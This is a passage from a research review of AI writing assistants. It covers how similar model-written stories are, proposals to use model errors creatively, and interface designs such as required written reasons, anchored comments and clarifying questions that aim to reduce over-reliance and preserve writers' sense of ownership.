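Homogenization, the growing similarity of texts by different people, gives writers another reason to want strange suggestions, even if these don't improve a reader's opinion of any single story. Newer, more capable models have not solved the problem.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories people posted on Reddit with stories ten models wrote from the same 44 prompts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released stronger models. For each comparison, a judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. People judged 100 sets of stories, and an automated method that agreed with them 82% of the time judged the rest.

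When a model wrote the first story, a human's story was a closer match than a model's in only 9% to 17% of cases. Even when a person wrote the first story, another person's story was the closer match only 31% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models produce a kind of average story, which is fairly close to many human stories but lacks what makes them differ from one another.

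Other research describes this average. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI stories explained their themes too much and favored tidy, single-thread plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models repeatedly produced stories about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

Asking for variety did little to help. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories by models in their group and asked for one as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. They also varied the temperature of three versions of OLMo, an openly available model, from 0.2 to 1.0, but this made a clear difference only to the version that had not yet been trained on people's preferences.

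They cite research suggesting that later training makes models put so much probability on one next word that temperature has little effect. In the invented example of the new shoe, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the probability of "sock" from 67% to 51%. If training had changed the three words' scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, the same doubling would cut it only from 99% to 92%. Raising the temperature, as Roemmele and Gordon did in 2018, may therefore not be enough for developers who want stranger suggestions from a current model.

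People can restore some of the variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), different contributors, human or AI, planned, wrote, reviewed and revised each story in turn. Readers who did not know who had contributed rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. Stories by GPT-4 Turbo alone averaged 5.10 and stories by people alone 4.35, but the human stories differed from one another much more. When a person wrote the plan and the AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. When a person did the revising, the stories were also more varied but less creative.

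In a rare case from one of the all-human chains, strange text led to a story that readers preferred. The prompt was about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft ignored it and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next writer reinterpreted the scene as the AI's first experience of having a body, and the average creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Supporters of incoherent suggestions hope for this kind of result, but Li and colleagues picked the story as an illustration, only four readers rated each version, and a person, not an AI, wrote the strange draft. Across the all-human chains, revision did not significantly change creativity.

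### Model errors as creative material

*E.A.R.T.H* (Peng and Mao, 2025) proposes a procedure that produces errors on purpose by generating unlikely text, then selects and refines the most promising examples. Peng and Mao tested it on advertising slogans from Llama 2. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 increased an automatic creativity score from 1.18 to 1.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score rose to 1.90 after the program wrote variations and selected the best.

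The increase from selection is less impressive than it looks, because the program chose slogans using the same kind of score that Peng and Mao used to measure success. Improbable wording also raises the score, which should have given the high-temperature slogans an advantage. Even so, they scored barely higher, and some were not strange at all, such as "Elevate Your Life. Ignite Your Soul." Five people rated 50 slogans from the end of the process, mostly around 4 out of 5, but they had no ordinary slogans for comparison, and no writers used the system.

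Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), in *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, propose using a model's hallucinations (false or invented statements) as a form of imagination. They trained a small version of Llama on 5,000 examples of surreal writing, including a description of what a supernova tastes like. Ten early users tried it in storytelling and mixed-reality tasks, and one described "being nudged sideways, off-script in the best way". This is evidence that some people enjoyed the system and thought it gave them ideas, but the study had no comparison group and nobody rated any writing.

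Neither system really tests whether mistakes are valuable. When someone trains a model to write surreal metaphors, the strangeness is intended, and such metaphors can become clichés too. The elephant in the film-and-fiction editor was surprising partly because nobody had been trying to produce a surprise.

### A test that could settle the question

In a decisive experiment, each participant would write several short stories with help from the same current model. The model would offer a different kind of suggestion for each story, with the kinds in random order and the suggestions always at the same points in the writing.

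The simplest way to make suggestions incoherent but still well written would be to swap them between writers. The model would continue each person's story as usual, but in one condition the writer would see a continuation meant for someone else's story. It would be as fluent as the ordinary suggestions but wouldn't fit. Instructing the model to write odd suggestions would also change their style, so researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the style or from the poor fit. Designers who want to know whether such instructions work could add them as a separate condition.

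| What the writer sees | What a comparison with swapped suggestions would show |
|---|---|
| The model's continuation of the writer's own story | Whether poor fit helps or harms |
| A few random words from a dictionary | Whether a language model adds anything to chance |
| A prompt written by a person | Whether AI is better than an ordinary book of writing exercises |
| Nothing | Whether the suggestions are worth the interruption |

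The random words matter most for the argument made by GPT-2 users. If random words worked as well as the swapped suggestions, writers could get the same benefit from a dictionary. Wu and colleagues also call for a comparison with tools that don't use AI.

Writers would report how much they enjoyed each session and where their ideas came from. Readers who did not know which condition each story came from would rate its creativity, its coherence and how much they enjoyed it separately, because a strange idea might raise one rating and lower another. They would rate each story before and after the writer had time to revise it, since an idea that spoils a first draft may improve the second. The researchers would also measure how similar the stories were, because a reader of one story cannot judge that.

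The experiment would need fewer writers if each one wrote in every condition. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, it would need about 16(1 − r)/d² writers in all, instead of 16/d² in each group, where r is the correlation between two stories by the same person. If r were 0.5, about 200 writers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The writers should include people with high and low scores on a test of creativity, because these two groups benefited so differently from GPT-4's ideas.

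Strange suggestions could still have a benefit that average ratings don't show. They might ruin most stories but greatly improve a few, and a writer can throw the failures away. Suppose they lowered the average rating by 0.2 points but raised the standard deviation from 1 point to 1.3. Someone who wrote only one story could expect a lower rating with them. But if ratings follow a bell curve, the best of five stories is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. The best of five would therefore be about 1.3 points above the ordinary average with strange suggestions, compared with 1.16 points with ordinary ones.

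These numbers are invented, and the design fiction stories showed no such pattern. Their creativity ratings varied about as much with GPT-2 as without it, though that variation combines disagreements between raters with differences between stories. A wider spread helps only writers who can tell which of their strange stories is the good one, so the experiment should also have each person write several stories with each kind of suggestion and choose the best before seeing any ratings.

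## Whether changes to the tool help writers judge suggestions and keep control

Writers still have to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues suggested that teaching them how a tool works may not help. Designers have therefore tried changing the tool, some to get writers to judge suggestions more carefully and others to keep writers in control. A tool could achieve one of these aims without the other.

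### Making people stop before they accept

In medicine, checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression of a case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried similar interruptions with people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI offered advice and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its mistakes came from overlooking something on the plate, so people could catch them by studying the photograph.

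Two ordinary designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation. Three others added friction by making people click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These three did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
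| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with friction. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that friction made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

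Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for it is mixed. People found designs with friction more complex than those without, but often did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the two kinds or wanted to use them. People who trusted or liked their tool more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who kept the version users preferred could easily increase over-reliance.

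The same problem appeared when people judged AI writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people rated whether an AI's plan and draft were ready to use, answered questions about the plan, and rated them again. One group was asked what the AI had assumed at some step. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions did not help further. Yet people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. Their task was also closer to editing than writing, because they had no part in writing the drafts.

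### Requiring a written reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, September 2026) tested friction in an experiment on people's own writing. Students in a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how data could test that position. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal. The researchers had instructed the model to write four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, and a note warned every student that AI content can include mistakes.

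| Part of the proposal | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|
| Theory | Cite an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | Add a data source that has nothing to do with the question |
| Analysis | Interpret the possible results in a way that does not follow logically |
| Structure | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which does not suit a short proposal |

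All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 of them also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who gave no reasons accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Those who gave reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, a gap of 45 points. The small difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but students who gave reasons accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often.

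This is the clearest evidence that a change to a writing tool can improve judgment. The students did not reject more sound suggestions, as they would have if they had simply become more suspicious. The gain is also large compared with the gain from explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, where a similar gap grew from under 2 points to about 8, though the tasks were very different.

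Students who had to give reasons still accepted many flawed suggestions. With four flawed and four sound suggestions, these acceptance rates mean that about 32% of the suggestions accepted by this group were flawed, compared with about 45% for students who did not have to give reasons. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions, as did 20 of the 65 who did not have to.

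Tao and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on each decision. Being asked for a reason may also hint that something is wrong. A comparison group that wrote something unrelated to each suggestion's quality would help test this. Tao and colleagues also did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

### What students wrote, and what went wrong in the third group

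Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote only "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", or appealed to a general rule such as "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's output. Some students who rejected suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed one.

Students could also reject a false suggestion for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Their most common reason for rejecting the invented theory was that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. Of the 24 who said this, 18 gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false. Students who rejected the illogical interpretation usually identified what was wrong with it. They could find that fault by reading the sentence carefully,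 while discovering that the theory was invented took outside knowledge or a search.

Friction may therefore most help people who already know the subject. Tao and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because the activity was anonymous. Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence of a similar inequality. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed demanding thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove.

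A third group of students in Tao and colleagues' experiment could accept all the suggestions at once, reject them all, or accept some. This copied the way chatbots often end a list of edits by offering to apply everything. Because of a setup error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion, so the researchers could use only the initial choice of all, none or some. In this group, 32% accepted everything, almost the same as the 31% among students who had to decide on each suggestion without giving a reason.

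Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons makes people think, but extra clicks do not. The claim about clicks goes further than their data. Separate decisions did not reduce wholesale acceptance, but they may have helped the other two-thirds of students choose better. The fault in the third group removed the evidence that would have shown whether they did.

### Suggestions that need the writer's input

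Other designers have focused on control by making tools that produce little unless the writer keeps taking part. Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, built two prototypes for revising a text. In the first, the writer asks a chatbot for a revision but then has to type out its answer, using buttons that offer the next few words. The second highlights places the writer might change, and pointing at one reveals a word that hints at a possible change.

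They propose comparing tools by an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = entropy of the text or edits the system produces ÷ entropy of what the writer puts in

Entropy measures how much information something carries, based on how unpredictable it is. A one-line prompt that produces a whole essay has a high ratio of output to input. A button that accepts or rejects an edit carries at most 1 bit. Choosing among three equally likely phrases carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a writer who makes 150 such choices contributes up to about 240 bits. But a writer who always taps the first button contributes almost no information, because that choice is perfectly predictable. The ratio therefore depends on how people use a tool as well as on its design. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could still accept suggestions quickly without thinking.

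The researchers tested the prototypes only informally, on themselves and a few others, so they have no ratings of control or ownership and no measure of text quality. They found both prototypes useful for trimming and clarifying sentences but not for larger revisions, because the tools draw attention to one small choice at a time.

An experiment with a less demanding tool suggests that requiring writers to request and judge suggestions may not be enough to protect their sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote with short suggestions that they had to request with a click and then accept or ignore. Their sense of ownership was still about 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote alone. Presenting the suggestions as advice from a coach with a name and personality reduced the loss only slightly, to about 0.85 points. The suggestions made writing less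 work, and evaluators found the texts broadly similar in quality, though slightly worse with the ordinary suggestions.

### How much effort ownership costs

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and space exploration. They wrote one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. On a five-point scale, their sense of ownership averaged 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot. The table shows how much higher it was in each other condition.

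| Condition | Increase in ownership |
|---|---|
| Writing alone | 2.71 |
| The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Each reply was one sentence | 1.38 |
| Replies appeared for 15 seconds at a time, and copying was impossible | 1.21 |
| The writer drafted an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
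| Replies appeared only while the writer held down four keys | 1.00 |

The two largest increases among the friction designs came from chatbots that supplied little or no text to use. This fits Joshi and Vogel's earlier finding that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* reports that techniques such as their delay for short prompts, a similar kind of friction, can increase ownership. After a distracting task, people also recalled much more of what they had written with the questioning chatbot than with the ordinary one.

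All six designs took writers longer than the ordinary chatbot and, on average, longer than writing alone. The minimum prompt length more than doubled the time, from 3.2 minutes to 6.6. A writer who cared only about ownership would therefore have done better to write the paragraph without the chatbot. Adding friction makes sense only if the AI still contributes something worthwhile, such as ideas or corrections. Chen and Gero did not rate the paragraphs, so they could not tell whether it did.

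Some people also avoided the effort. One added strings of single letters to reach the minimum prompt length, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Like the students who wrote "Not really necessary" every time, they met the tool's requirements without doing the thinking it was supposed to encourage.

### Comments beside the text

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that attaches the AI's comments to particular passages of a document, as a colleague might do in a word processor. Twenty-two students revised four sample essays from a college entrance exam, two with this tool and two with a chat window.

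When students edited grammar and style using chat, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the essay. With comments, they pasted 35 words at a time and changed 6.8%. When they worked on argument and structure, they again pasted less with comments than with chat, but changed a similar share of the essay. One student said that with chat they "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay", while the comments made them think about which changes they wanted.

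Students felt more in control with the comments, giving an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for chat. Their agreement that they were the main contributor to the revision averaged 4.0 with comments and 2.3 with chat. But they found the work harder with comments, rating mental demand at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for chat, and effort at 73, compared with 41. Frustration did not differ significantly, and several students described the extra thought as a benefit.

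The difference may be due to the length and content of the feedback rather than its position. Chat replies averaged about 300 words, and many contained rewritten text that students could paste, while the comments averaged 29 words each. Students might have felt just as much in control if a chat window had given them short comments and no rewritten passages. They were also revising someone else's essays, so their ratings describe ownership of the revision. People could feel more strongly about changes to their own stories.

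Lou and colleagues write that the quality of the revisions was comparable but report no quality scores. They also didn't plant errors in the AI's feedback. Smaller changes are easier to inspect, but the experiment doesn't show that students rejected more bad changes.

### An editor next to the chat

A hybrid interface puts a chat window beside a document that both the writer and the AI can edit, as some commercial chatbots now do. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace compared a hybrid interface with a plain chat window at a Sydney museum in 2023, using GPT-3.5. Visitors wrote very short science fiction stories set after 2050, 11 with the hybrid and 12 with chat alone.

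People using the hybrid tended to agree more that the story contained their own words and less that the AI had done most of the work. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Participants' comments followed the same pattern. One chat user compared the process to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake it, and said it felt like cheating. Hybrid users more often described writing something first and asking the AI to improve it. But one felt that "the style of the writing no longer feels like mine", even though the story was still their own.

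In a second study, 25 people used a newer version running on GPT-4o. Most enjoyed it, and several said it gave them more control than the chatbots they knew, but the study had no comparison group. Two people who said the AI had done most of the work thought the shared editor made no difference, so the design may mainly help people who already want to write.

Several people could not tell which words the AI had changed. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to preserve control, because writers can't reject edits they haven't seen. Highlighting the AI's edits would address this without burdening the writer much. Neither study had anyone rate the quality of the stories.

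### Showing the model's assumptions first

The Proactive Co-Creator, which Wang and Pushkarna presented in November 2026, acts before the model generates a story, image or video, whereas these other tools show the writer some text first and then try to influence what happens next. Wang and Pushkarna worry that a polished first version locks people's ideas in place, so that every later change is based on the AI's choices.

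Besides asking questions, the tool draws a diagram of its interpretation of the prompt. Solid borders mark things the person mentioned, and dashed borders mark things the model has inferred. For a prompt about a party of cats, the model might add a patio. The person can remove the patio, change how the elements relate, or adjust features such as the tone of a story. A setting controls how much the model may invent. The person can check the revised prompt before the tool generates anything.

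The eight colleagues who tried it generally felt in control. Half felt that the result was very much theirs, but the others felt little ownership. One had started without an idea of their own, and another saw a company logo in an output and thought of the artists whose work had trained the model. A third felt little ownership because they had only chosen from the options offered at each step. Wang and Pushkarna suggest that showing assumptions may increase people's sense of ownership more when they already know what they want to make.

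All eight participants said that the tool's clarifying questions gave them a greater sense of agency than their usual tools did. That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. After a demonstration and half an hour of use, participants compared the tool with their memories of other AI tools. Five of the eight worked in AI research and engineering, and nobody judged the quality of what participants made.

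### Whether one design can do both

The studies have measured different things, which makes it hard to say whether one tool can support both careful judgment and control.

| Design | Control | Ownership | Text quality | Telling good suggestions from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Not reported | Not reported | Not assessed | Gap of 45 points, compared with 16 |
| Comments attached to passages | 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for chat | 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for chat | No scores | Not tested |
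| Chat with a shared editor | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not rated | Not tested |
| Assumptions shown first | 3.9 out of 5, where 3 means no change | 3.2 on the same scale | Not rated | Not tested |

None of these designs has been shown to improve both writers' judgment of suggestions and their sense of control. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other, since people in the cover-letter experiment could feel in control while missing errors.

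The most effective ways of increasing ownership may leave writers few suggestions to judge. A chatbot that only asks questions, for example, protects the writer's ownership by offering no sentences to accept. When writers give written reasons for their decisions, they are responding to suggestions the AI has already made, and a student who explains eight good decisions may still feel that the AI directed the revision.

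Having the writer answer first looks like a promising way to help writers both judge suggestions and keep control. It was one of the three designs that reduced over-reliance in the experiment with meals. In Chen and Gero's study, it increased ownership by only about 1 point. But when interviewers later asked which kind of friction had given people the greatest sense of ownership, it was the second most common answer, and people liked having to state their own view before the AI elaborated on it. Combining this step with comments attached to passages might help with both aims, but none of these studies tested that combination.

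Requiring writers to put in extra effort also takes away some of their control. A writer who has to compose a 20-word request to get a synonym can no longer decide how to work, even if the finished paragraph feels more like their own. Some writers in earlier interviews wanted to choose which parts of the job to hand over, and a tool that made this choice for them would do little to protect their control.

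### The cost in time and creative flow

Tao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much time it takes to write reasons for each decision. Students who did not accept every suggestion typically took about two minutes to make eight decisions without reasons and five minutes with them, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The requirement kept each student from accepting about one flawed suggestion, so avoiding one error took about three extra minutes.

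However, half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If only 5 in 100 were flawed and students behaved the same way, writing 100 reasons would take about 37 extra minutes and prevent 1.2 errors. That might be worthwhile for a thesis, where a single invented reference can do real damage, but few people would accept it for routine emails.

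For a fiction writer, being interrupted may matter more than the time lost. One designer who tried the Proactive Co-Creator said its questions had exposed things they hadn't thought through. They also found themselves thinking about the process instead of what they were making, and said the tool's notifications "took me out of creative mindset". They couldn't decide whether this was good or bad. Both reactions are plausible, because a question about the narrator's motives may help a writer who is planning a story but disrupt one who is in the middle of a sentence.

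Friction seems easier to justify when the extra effort goes into the writing. One participant in Chen and Gero's study found the chatbot's questions helpful, but when replies kept disappearing, they worried about the lost information instead of developing their ideas. These tasks were a paragraph or a short story that someone else had requested, so we can't tell from them how repeated questions would affect a novelist whose work is going well.

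### Whether useful oddities would survive

Friction that leads writers to reject errors might also lead them to reject the strange suggestions that some writers value. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment kept accepting sound suggestions when they had to give reasons, but those suggestions were sensible improvements to a proposal. The experiment therefore does not show whether writers would also keep accepting suggestions that are strange but useful.

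It is somewhat concerning that many students rejected the invented theory only because it contradicted their views. A real theory could have been a valuable counterargument, and they might have rejected it for the same reason. Asking writers for a reason favors suggestions that fit what they already think, because those are the easiest to defend. The writer who received pictures of elephants could not have explained why a detective story needed an elephant until after writing the next few lines.

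The risk depends on how the suggestion helps. A writer who uses suggestions like a coin flip, to find out what they want, benefits from reading and rejecting them, so adding friction before acceptance would not reduce that benefit. Having to say why a sentence is wrong might even make the writer's preference clearer. Arnold and Kim illustrate this with an invented Wikipedia editor who sees the suggestions "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking" for a book, realizes that all three exaggerate, and goes back to the article to find out what is important about the book.

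Each request would still take longer. By the earlier estimate, a writer using the film-and-fiction editor spent about 52 seconds on suggestions for each useful leap. Adding 22 seconds to write a reason for every set, including the rejected ones, would raise that to a little over two minutes. A writer who values suggestions because they are easy to ignore would probably stop asking for them. Requiring reasons only for acceptance would avoid most of the added time, but it would also make rejecting easier than accepting, so writers might reject sound suggestions.

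The tool could instead match its question to the kind of writing. "How do you know this is true?" is useful for a claim in an essay but pointless for an elephant in a story. A novelist might gain more from "What would have to change for this to fit?", or from a tool whose output needs rewriting, like the rough fragments in Ai.llude. The tool could also let writers set odd suggestions aside without accepting or rejecting them, so they don't have to defend an idea before trying it.

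A tool could not reliably choose the right question by itself, since the same oddity can be a mistake in one story and a joke in another. Writers would have to decide when to turn on questions that slow them down, perhaps leaving them off for a first draft and using them later to check facts and continuity. This would keep writers in control, but those who trust a tool too much have little reason to turn the questions on.
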